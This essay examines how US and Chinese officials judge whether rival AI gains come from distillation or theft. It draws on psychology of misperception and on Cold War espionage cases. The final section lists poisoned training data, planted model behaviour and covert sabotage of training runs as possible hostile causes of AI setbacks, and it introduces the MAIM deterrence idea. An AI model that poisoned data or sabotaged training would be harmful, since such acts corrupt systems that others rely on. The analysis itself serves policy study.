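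When a rival makes an AI gain, this tendency leads a government to see scattered acts as a national programme. One engineer may use a reseller's account, a team at another company may collect training data, and a ministry may subsidise electricity, all without consulting each other. From abroad, these acts can look like a single plan that produced a strong model. The September advisory made a similar inference when it moved from the conduct of six companies to the strategy of "the China-based AI sector". That inference may have been justified, but it needed evidence of coordination as well as copying.

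Some of the activity may not be distillation. Qian told Thorbecke (2026) in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* that students, professors and other curious people in China use American models through grey-market resellers. Qian thought the claim that all these accounts belonged to a systematic distillation effort was probably overblown.

Beijing can make the same mistake. In 2026 Washington abruptly restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's top models, which locked out some of the company's own staff, and soon reversed the decision. A Chinese analyst might see this as practice for a plan to cut China off, though an American might see it as confusion.

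Jervis developed these ideas in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide, the book adds that governments exaggerate how central they are to other governments' policies. His 1968 article gives part of the reason: a government knows its own influence on a rival better than it knows the other influences. American companies can likewise count the answers that Moonshot took from their models, but not the experiments that Moonshot's engineers ran, so they overestimate the American contribution. Jervis's idea concerned political decisions and applied mainly when a government liked the result, so applying it here is a stretch.

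### Character and circumstance

People often attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College study, reviews experiments on this bias. In one, American participants who knew that a speaker had been paid to argue for a position still assumed that the speaker believed it. In another, Americans predicting whether someone would help a stranger relied on that person's past helpfulness and tended to ignore the present situation, while Korean participants considered both.

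A company may copy American AI models because it cannot get enough chips and the models' answers are cheap. An observer who ignores these circumstances will attribute the copying to the company's character and expect it to continue when answers become expensive, while one who considers them will expect the company to switch to other methods.

This bias alone does not lead to accusations of theft, however. Abbe notes that Western observers tend to credit achievement to intelligence or talent, which should lead them to give DeepSeek's engineers too much credit. Hostility between groups changes the result. In 1979 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew described an "ultimate attribution error", in which prejudiced people explain a disliked group's successes by luck, unusual effort or some special advantage. The accusation that DeepSeek secretly obtained answers from American models fits this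 pattern, whether or not it is true.

The evidence that Americans are more prone to these errors than Chinese people is mixed. In one comparison that Abbe cites, Chinese newspapers put more weight on circumstances than American ones when explaining murders. But a study that gave Americans and Chinese people 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences, and Chinese commentary on AI often explains actions by character. In *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, a July 2026 report in the state newspaper Global Times, the trade researcher Zhou Mi attributed American accusations to "anxiety" and a "technological hegemony mindset". Zhou did not consider that the Americans might have been reacting to something Chinese companies had done.

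Jervis thought that governments usually attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to the rival's own motives and miss how far it is a response to their own actions. Both countries' accounts seem to fit this pattern. Washington can overlook that its export controls help make copying attractive, and Beijing can overlook that copying contributes to American hostility.

### Do these biases favour hawks?

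In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had uncovered over 40 years and found that all of them favoured hawks, the advisers most willing to coerce or fight. These biases lead people to exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions, misjudge how the adversary sees them, and resist concessions, and they make leaders too optimistic at the start of a conflict.

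A government inclined to exaggerate bad intentions will find theft more plausible than discovery, and an order from Beijing more plausible than a company's own initiative. It may also discount an explanation because of who offers it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Moonshot says K3 improved because of its design. Washington has good reason not to take an accused company's word for this, but it would be wrong to give as little weight to technical details that outsiders could check.

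Kahneman and Renshon said that hawks are not always wrong, citing the British debates before the Second World War. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) quotes their acknowledgment that most of their evidence came from outside international politics.

Later researchers tested whether such biases disappear when people decide together, as governments do. In three large group experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) found that groups were as biased as individuals, with or without a leader, and that diverse groups did no better. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information. If the same holds for judgments about AI, a committee that decides in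 the first week that a rival's success came from theft will be hard to persuade otherwise later.

### Experiments in China and the United States

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In a security dilemma, one country takes a step it considers defensive, the other sees a threat and responds, and neither realises how it looks to the other. The experiments found that ordinary people in both countries think in ways that would produce this result, and the pattern was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

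The researchers also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's perspective. This changed which policies respondents preferred, but often led them to favour escalation over cooperation. Abbe concludes that taking an adversary's perspective can make matters worse when people already feel threatened. The same could happen with AI. An American who imagines being a Chinese engineer without enough chips may sympathise, but may also notice how strong the engineer's motive to steal is.

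Other remedies have not worked well either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to reduce the sense of threat, but none easily did so. The four were the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma.

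These respondents were members of the public. Officials have more experience, secret information and expert staff, but these advantages may matter less than they seem to. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that officials can react the same way. They are much weaker evidence of how often officials misjudge a new AI model, because respondents were answering questions about security, not weighing access logs or test scores.

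*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024) examines 2,685 foreign policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings. So who explains a Chinese model to the president may affect how the president responds to it.

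### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies relied on what they routinely counted, especially the adversary's weapons.

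Both habits could distort judgments about AI. A screenshot of a Chinese model calling itself Claude is vivid, so a minister will remember it longer than a statistical analysis of the same behaviour. Agencies that count accounts, requests and tokens may treat the totals as a measure of how much copying helped, as the September advisory arguably did. Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of intentions, though, so her findings are only a guide to what might go wrong in judging the source of a technical gain.

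Leaders also differ in how they interpret a rival's signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment on members of Israel's parliament. The members' general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found a foreign country's signals, but their military or political experience did not. Two experienced officials could therefore read the same advisory and reach different conclusions about Beijing.

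### Who gains from each explanation?

Even people with no psychological bias may have commercial reasons to prefer one explanation. Thorbecke argues that Silicon Valley hopes the charge of theft will stop people adopting cheaper Chinese models, and notes that Elon Musk, whose company makes AI models, told a federal court that distillation was "standard practice". The charge also reassures investors, who would worry more about a rival that had matched an expensive model through its own research than about one that had copied it.

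Government officials can agree with the companies about theft while resisting them on regulation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told a congressional committee in September 2026 that the large laboratories must not be allowed to capture their regulators. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he also called distillation a polite scientific word for stealing.

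Security agencies have their own reasons to be suspicious. Jervis noted that some parts of a bureaucracy consider it their duty to suspect every other state. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, a 2023 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argued that the Chinese and American security bureaucracies encourage mistrust and pessimistic assumptions. Analysts may also face an inquiry if a theft they missed comes to light, but they may never find out that they wrongly suspected one, because companies can rarely prove that they did not copy something.

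An agency's specialty may also affect what it finds. CAISI, which tests models, took Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign of depth in the Chinese industry. The FBI, NSA and CISA, which deal with spies and intruders, described an industry built on copying. The two statements were made ten months apart and new evidence emerged in between, so the difference doesn't prove that specialty shaped either assessment.

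The Chinese government gains from claiming self-reliance, its official goal. In Global Times, Zhou credited China's progress to its large market, sustained innovation, infrastructure and supply chains. Industry analyst Xiang Ligang was more careful, saying that Chinese AI did not rely solely on American computing resources.

An incentive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, but statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Xiang concedes some dependence by saying "solely". Greg Brockman refused in July to say that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, which is informative because OpenAI would have gained from an accusation.

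### When suspicion is reasonable

American officials have better reasons for suspicion than bias or self-interest. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets, and Anthropic matched some of the traffic it detected to senior Moonshot staff. Jervis thought that a person with reason to believe a rival is aggressive is being logical, not prejudiced, in distrusting its moves. He pointed out that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted each Nazi action into an existing theory, though Churchill's theory happened to be right.

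It can also make sense to act on a suspicion that is probably mistaken. Suppose that a gain has a probability *p* of resting on theft, that missing a theft costs *M*, and that a false accusation costs *F*. Accusing the rival is the cheaper choice on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false accusation does harm *F* and a missed theft does 4*F*, accusing does less expected harm than staying silent when the chance of theft is above 20%. In ten cases, each with a 30% chance of theft, a government that always accuses its rival will be wrong about seven times, for a total harm of 7*F*. One that never accuses will miss about three thefts, for a total harm of 12*F*, so always accusing is the better policy even though most of the accusations are false.

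Frequent accusations, even false ones, are therefore not evidence of bias. A better test is whether the government's stated confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the cases it calls 80% likely turn out to be real. The calculation justifies acting when theft is 30% likely, but not telling ministers or the public that it is certain. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’* reports that in July 2026 Bessent spoke of "theft" and "counterfeit goods" in the same interview in which he said the administration would be looking into the matter.

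The result also depends on counting all the harm a false accusation does. *F* includes both the damage to relations with the rival and the harm from underrating its researchers.

### The belief that a rival can only copy

Bessent's remark in Dallas on 8 September 2026 that China could "never get ahead" is an example of underrating a rival. El Comercio's *No habrá un pasado mañana si China gana la carrera* ("There will be no day after tomorrow if China wins the race") reports that he compared distillation to copying homework over someone's shoulder, which never earns a higher grade.

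The same day, at an event in Washington, he warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The audiences may explain the difference. Bloomberg thought the Washington remarks were aimed at Americans who oppose new data centres, and fear is a better argument for building them than confidence.

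Bessent's objection to a pause makes sense only if China can advance by itself. He said that the US could not pause because China would not. But if Chinese companies could only copy, an American pause would soon leave them with nothing new to copy, and they would have to stop too. The statements therefore conflict even if they are taken to mean that China will stay behind only as long as the US keeps moving.

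A government can exaggerate a rival's hostility and underrate its ability at the same time. Kahneman and Renshon's list of biases includes both seeing evil intentions and being overconfident. A feeling of superiority may even contribute to fear. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy found that a sense of their state's power makes people rely more on gut feeling and perceive larger threats. The evidence came from experiments in the US and China, a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American officials during the Cold War.

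The belief that a rival can only copy leads officials to underestimate that rival. A strong new model should normally raise an official's estimate of the laboratory that made it. An official who assumes the model was copied will instead raise the estimate of how much the laboratory stole and leave the estimate of its researchers unchanged. After several such models, the official still expects the rival to stall once companies block the copying. The government may then concentrate on blocking accounts and neglect to prepare for a rival that no longer needs them. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) lists overconfidence and failure to prepare among the ways misjudging an adversary can contribute to war.

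An official can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence would count against the belief. Good evidence would be a Chinese model that clearly led every American model at some task, since nobody could have supplied it with better answers. By the time Bessent spoke in Dallas, Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in Arena's coding tests. That result is hard to reconcile with "never", although one set of tests does not put China ahead in AI.

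## What did earlier disputes over stolen technology turn out to show?

American officials were underrating rivals long before Kimi K3. Three older cases are especially well documented: the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, the quiet Soviet submarines of the 1980s and the small Chinese nuclear warheads of the 1990s. In each case, people argued over how much stolen or illegally sold technology had contributed to the rival's unexpected success.

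### The Soviet atomic bomb

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The dust came from an atomic bomb that the Soviet Union had tested in Kazakhstan five days earlier. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents about the episode, calls the test a jolt for American intelligence analysts, who had thought a Soviet test was probably years away.

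The analysts' first estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was their most accurate. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) reports that in October 1946, with very little evidence, a CIA office predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the office considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr, another paper from three weeks after the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

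The estimate depended mainly on uranium. The best ore under American control was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium, and the Western allies restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts therefore expected slow progress, however good the Soviet scientists were. But they were wrong about the ore, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

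The CIA had evidence that could have corrected this mistake. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium.

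In June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a project that size. They could instead have taken the calcium as a sign that their estimates were too low. Jervis found a similar mistake in the Norwegian case, where officials fitted new information into a theory they already held.

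Steury notes that, until at least July 1950, the CIA office also believed the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Some politicians were more suspicious. At a congressional hearing in October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets could have "stumble[d] on to the very best way" of making a bomb without help. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, credited the quality of Soviet science.

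Johnson was right to be suspicious, and American intelligence had missed a real theft. In January 1950, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb in Britain and at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He had described the design of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. According to a summary by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the historian David Holloway found that Fuchs gave the Soviets key information about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a nuclear explosion.

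Holloway's research suggests that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, Burr reports. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet bomb project, gave a similar figure, "maybe one or two years at most", in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had a reason to give a low figure, because Soviet scientists and spies later competed for the credit. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers said their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists responded by publishing the secret record, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. They conceded that the stolen information had helped them avoid false trails, but said it had left many questions they had to answer themselves.

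The historian Michael Gordin gives the spies less credit. The Jackson Free Press reviewer of his book *Red Cloud at Dawn* accepts his argument that Fuchs saved the Soviets time but that none of the spies' information was crucial. The hardest part of building a bomb is producing the fuel, and a drawing of the bomb does not help much with that. According to the review, the Soviets benefited most from reports the American government had published, above all the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the Manhattan Project. Gordin and Holloway do not necessarily disagree, since information can save a year without being indispensable.

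If spying saved the Soviets one or two years, it accounts for between a quarter and about half of the CIA's error. Without spying, they might have tested their bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two to three years before the date the CIA thought most probable. The CIA's 1946 estimate would have been right, and British intelligence, which forecast a bomb by January 1951, would have been close. The mistake about uranium probably mattered at least as much as the failure to notice the spies.

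Fuchs's exposure also had little, if any, effect on Truman's decision on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. British police arrested Fuchs two days later, and the public learned of it the day after that. A few American officials may already have known about his confession, but the government had been debating the hydrogen bomb since the autumn because of the Soviet test. The arrest added to the alarm in Washington and may have contributed to Truman's decision in March to speed up the work.

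Burr also describes the Soviet test as one of the causes of NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a huge increase in military spending. The Soviets had kept the test secret partly to avoid provoking the Americans into speeding up their own nuclear work. Americans would have had much the same reason for alarm if the Soviets had built the bomb without spies, because it would have been just as destructive.

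### Quiet submarines and the Toshiba machines

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. Soviet submarines were easy to hear for much of the Cold War but became much quieter in the 1980s. According to the Naval Submarine League, the new Akula class was quieter than the US had expected Soviet submarines to be before the early 1990s.

In 1987, American officials learned of an illegal sale that seemed to explain this. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg had secretly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines for shaping propellers. A badly shaped propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily, and a machine that moves along many axes at once makes smoother, more accurate blades. The Western allies had agreed to export only two-axis machines to the Soviet Union, but the ones sold had nine axes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's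 *World Naval Developments* (1987).

A Pentagon source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* said a secret American assessment had found that the Soviets had gained seven to 10 years in propeller development. The source said it would cost the US $25 billion to $30 billion over the following 15 to 20 years to make up for this.

The evidence that the companies had broken the rules was strong. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they had made the machines look less advanced for export, and Kongsberg employees then restored the machines' full capabilities in Leningrad. There was much weaker evidence that the machines had made the submarines quieter, mainly because the dates did not fit.

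| Date | The machines | The submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | None of the disputed machines delivered | Soviet submarines begin to get quieter, according to the Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki |
| 1983 | Toshiba Machine ships four large machines | |
| By mid-1984 | Not yet ready for use | The Soviets have launched the first Akula |
| Autumn 1984 | The large machines are installed and fully tested | |
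| 1984 | Toshiba Machine ships four smaller machines | |

The autumn date comes from Kazuo Kumagai, who went to Leningrad as an interpreter for Toshiba's technicians. Kumagai had worked for the trading company that arranged the deal, so he had a reason to favour a late date. But King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* also says all the machines were working by late 1984. Kumagai said that two of the four large machines went to a shipyard that built only surface ships. Soviet technicians watched the work there by day and, Kumagai believed, copied it at night in a nearby yard that built submarines.

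The American naval analyst Norman Polmar therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had helped quieten the newest submarines. The launch date does not completely rule out their help, because a navy can replace a submarine's propeller later. But the Soviets had also reduced noise in ways that a better propeller would not explain. They had mounted engines and pumps so that less vibration reached the hull, and had reduced the noise of water flowing through the reactor's cooling system and around the hull.

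Polmar did expect the machines to cause the US "lots of problems" in the long run, because the Soviets could use them to make good propellers faster and more cheaply. So the Pentagon could have been partly right about future damage even if the machines did not explain the submarines already at sea.

The Soviets may have obtained other Western technology earlier. *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, a letter in the Los Angeles Times, said that Toshiba had admitted selling such technology as early as 1974 and that the Defense Department thought the Soviets could have been using it by 1981. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba*). An official Norwegian inquiry found that illegal exports were much more widespread than investigators had suspected (Los Angeles Times, *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). If an earlier sale was responsible,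 American officials were right that Western technology had helped the Soviets but wrong about which sale it was.

Spying is another possible explanation. The National Interest's *Victor III* (2024) credits secrets from John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for the Soviets for nearly two decades. Walker's information may have shown the Soviets how easily the Americans could hear their submarines, but they would still have had to work out how to make them quieter.

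Experts told The Christian Science Monitor that Soviet engineers had made much more progress than Western intelligence expected, and that leaks may have sped up improvements already well under way. Polmar said "we are looking for any excuse" other than the time, effort and money the Soviets had put in.

Congress acted before the dispute over dates was settled. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years, though the parent company said it had known nothing about its subsidiary's sale. Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington to calm lawmakers and found the atmosphere there "extremely severe", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The law Congress passed in 1988 was narrower. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred the parent company from most US government contracts for the same period.

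In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. Prosecutors had run out of time to charge anyone over the machines themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

These penalties were justifiable even if the machines had not made any submarine quieter, because the companies had knowingly broken export rules. The U.S. Naval Institute reported that the United States also demanded damages from Japan and Norway. That demand was justifiable only if the sale had made submarines quieter, and setting the amount would have required establishing how much of the quieting the sale had caused.

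### China's small warheads

Between 1992 and 1996, China tested a series of nuclear warheads that were small and light for their power. Small warheads fit on mobile missiles, which are harder for an enemy to destroy, and one missile can carry several. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999), American officials suspected espionage because they did not think Chinese scientists were advanced enough to produce such warheads themselves. This low opinion of Chinese scientists resembles Scott Bessent's view that Chinese AI companies can only copy.

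The evidence improved in 1995, when a Chinese person approached the CIA outside China with secret Chinese documents. One, dated 1988, contained design information about the W88, the most advanced small American warhead, which the US Navy carries on its Trident II missiles. It also contained technical information about five other warheads.

The document was good evidence that China had obtained American secrets, but the way it reached the CIA was strange. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in who delivered it. China may have wanted to make its agent look credible, deter the US by showing off its weapons, or set off a disruptive spy hunt. It may also have released the document by mistake. Another theory was that a rival of China had planted it.

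In May 1999, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published what became known as the Cox Report. The report said that China had stolen classified information about seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on US ballistic missiles. It concluded that the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own" and had helped it advance from 1950s-era weapons to modern ones in a handful of years. The committee's Republicans and Democrats approved the report unanimously.

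A month earlier, the intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious conclusion. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) confirmed that China had obtained nuclear secrets by espionage and concluded that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. The secrets helped Chinese scientists choose promising designs over less promising ones. Soviet scientists had described the benefit of their spies' information in much the same way.

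China had also learned from its own research, published papers, conversations with foreign scientists and declassified American documents. The agencies said they could not determine how much each source had contributed. They saw no sign that the information had yet led China to modernise its deployed missile force, though they thought it could help China later. An independent panel of weapons and security experts reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

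*The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment published in December 1999 (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), criticised the committee more severely. The assessment found that the Cox Report had not traced any Chinese weapon to American designs. The walk-in's document might prove that China had seen classified information, but it did not show where the leak had happened or that the warheads China had tested were based on that information.

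In the Stanford chapter on nuclear weapons, the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky considered how China might use stolen information. Computer models of nuclear explosions would add to China's knowledge, but American weapons designers did not think the models alone would let it field a new warhead. China would also need nuclear tests, which it had stopped in July 1996.

The committee's report described China as a country in which a few Communist Party leaders directed military, government and commercial activity towards common goals. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston called this a caricature, because Chinese organisations constantly bargain and compete with one another. The committee also took a policy on converting military factories to mean that China's whole civilian economy served the army, although those factories employed about 7% of workers in state industry. Jervis described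 this tendency to see a rival as more centralised than it is.

Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. The Stanford group had acknowledged that such evidence might exist. As with Michael Kratsios's charge against Moonshot in 2026, outsiders could point out that officials had published too little to prove their case, but could not show that the officials were wrong.

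Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, thought China had made important advances without espionage. The Chinese scientists, who had an obvious interest in presenting the work as their own, told him that they began working on small warheads in the 1970s but, for lack of powerful computers, did not succeed until a test in September 1992.

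A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that China had nearly duplicated the W88. The board endorsed the intelligence agencies' assessment.

### Wen Ho Lee

The search for the person who had leaked the W88 secrets went badly from the start. In 1995 the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, asked weapons experts to study the evidence. They concluded that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information, and the department then opened an inquiry to find the source.

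In *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, the Attorney General's Review Team later found that the Energy Department had misdescribed the experts' conclusion to the FBI. Because the FBI did not know how limited the leak was, it ignored many other people and places that could have been the source. The Energy Department's investigators looked at only some of its own sites. As they edited their report, they turned a broad list of possible suspects into what the reviewers called a "virtual indictment" of the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee and his wife, Sylvia.

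The FBI could have caught these errors, but it declined the Energy Department's invitation to take part in the experts' study and later accepted the inquiry's choice of suspect without checking how the investigators had made it. The reviewers thought Lee deserved investigation but should never have been almost the only suspect. They found no evidence of racial bias in the choice of Lee, who was born in Taiwan, but members of Congress and Asian American groups remained concerned about racial profiling.

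By January 1999, the FBI's New Mexico office was questioning whether Lee was the right suspect. Los Alamos fired him in March anyway, after newspapers had reported the W88 case. In November the FBI reportedly found that mistakes in the walk-in's document matched material from an organisation that assembled the weapons. The possible sources included Sandia National Laboratories, Lockheed Martin and the Navy. Distinctive mistakes are good evidence of where a copy came from, as a distinctive variation in an AI model's answers would be.

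The Justice Department indicted Lee the next month, but not for spying. Investigators had found that he had copied large amounts of nuclear weapons data onto portable tapes, seven of which were missing. The indictment had 59 counts, some carrying a possible life sentence. A judge ordered Lee held without bail, and he spent much of the next nine months in solitary confinement.

The case then weakened. Prosecutors had described the files as the "crown jewels" of the American nuclear programme, but the weapons expert John Richter testified that 99% of the information was publicly available. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee. It also emerged that the government had raised the files' security classification after firing Lee.

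In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, apologised for the way the government had held him, and said that top officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". The government never charged Lee with passing secrets to China or anyone else.

Lee had broken security rules, but the government's narrow search was slow to find even that. He had signed a waiver in 1995 that allowed Los Alamos to inspect his computer use, but an official missed it in the records, so the FBI went years without searching his files. The Justice Department's reviewers concluded that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime", according to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service.

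Investigators meanwhile widened their search to the Pentagon and its contractors. After translators worked through 13,000 pages of secret Chinese documents, the intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that China had stolen more missile technology than warhead secrets. In 2001 the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said he had no doubt espionage had occurred, but that nobody yet knew who had given China the information.

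Washington had acted long before then. Congress held more than 50 hearings, put the weapons laboratories under a new agency and restricted visits by foreign scientists. Some of these changes were worthwhile whoever had leaked the W88 secrets, because the Rudman board had found serious security problems at the laboratories. But the dispute damaged a small programme in which American and Chinese weapons scientists worked on ways to verify arms control agreements. China postponed or cancelled the programme's activities in 1999, although Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that it had leaked secrets.

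In October 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Two senators, one from each party, had argued that the treaty would limit what China could do with stolen designs, because China would need tests to turn them into reliable weapons. Congress might have given that argument more weight if it had shifted some of its attention from what China had taken to what China still needed.

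### Which parts of the accusations held up?

An accusation of theft usually includes three claims: that a theft or illegal sale took place, that it explains the rival's success, and that a particular person or company was responsible. In earlier disputes, some of these claims held up better than others.

| Dispute | Was there a theft or illegal sale? | How much of the gain did it explain? | Did officials identify the right culprit? |
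|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Yes, though US intelligence missed it at first | Probably one or two years | Yes. Fuchs confessed, though there were other spies. |
| Soviet submarines | Yes | Probably little of the quieting before 1985, and perhaps more later | Yes, for the sale. Other sales or spies may have mattered more. |
| Chinese warheads | Yes, according to US intelligence | Unknown, though it probably sped up China's work | No. Investigators focused on Lee and never proved who leaked the W88 secrets. |

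The first claim held up best, while the second was the hardest to establish and the easiest to exaggerate. Even with decades of research and access to Soviet records, historians can give only a rough figure for the bomb, and nobody has a good figure for the warheads.

In all three disputes, American officials had also underestimated what the rival could do by itself. They were wrong about Soviet uranium, and experts later said they had been wrong about Soviet naval engineering too. Their doubts about Chinese weapons scientists were at least partly mistaken, since China had a capable nuclear programme of its own. When a rival's progress surprises a government, the government's own bad forecast may be part of the reason, and discovering a theft does not correct that forecast.

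However, three famous disputes cannot show how often accusations of theft are true. People remember these cases partly because investigators found a real spy or an illegal sale. An accusation that collapsed within a month would probably have left few records and attracted few historians, and undiscovered thefts would not be on anyone's list. In addition, all three accusers were American. Even if someone had picked the cases at random, three true accusations would be weak evidence of the general rate. If only half of all accusations were true, a random sample of three would still all be true one time in eight.

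## What happens when a setback is blamed on a rival?

In the disputes over the Soviet bomb, quiet submarines and Chinese warheads, American officials were trying to explain a rival's success. Large AI projects often go wrong without anyone interfering, but when a government's own project fails, a rival is an obvious suspect.

Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, released in 2024, or about one every three hours. They attributed 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. In six cases, chips had produced wrong results without reporting an error, which can spoil a model while its training appears to be going well. A saboteur who caused a few more failures like these might easily have escaped notice.

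Even a correct finding of sabotage does not show that a rival state was responsible, because insiders can also sabotage AI training. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. The intern was reportedly unhappy with how the team shared its computing power.

Most kinds of setback have both an ordinary and a hostile explanation.

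| Setback | Ordinary cause | Hostile cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run fails | A programming error or badly chosen settings | An intruder changed the code | Records of who changed what, and when |
| Training data is corrupt | Careless collection or cleaning | Someone planted misleading material | The origin of the bad material |
| Hardware breaks | Heat, wear or a manufacturing defect | Someone tampered with the equipment | Failure rates for the same part elsewhere |
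| A model behaves badly | Flawed training | Someone planted the behaviour | Whether earlier versions did the same |

Much of this evidence shows what went wrong but not why. A developer can return to a saved copy of the model and repeat part of the training. If the fault comes back, the cause is probably in the code or the data rather than a passing hardware error. But an engineer could have introduced the problem by mistake, or a spy could have planted it deliberately.

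Saboteurs try to make their damage look like ordinary failure, so a lack of obvious signs is only weak evidence that nobody interfered. But if officials treat a lack of signs as proof that the attacker was clever, nothing an investigator finds could clear the rival.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of AI deterrence that relies partly on covert sabotage. They think a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate every other country. They therefore expect rivals to disable any project to build it before it succeeds, and they think a government that expected this would hesitate to start one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,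 or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

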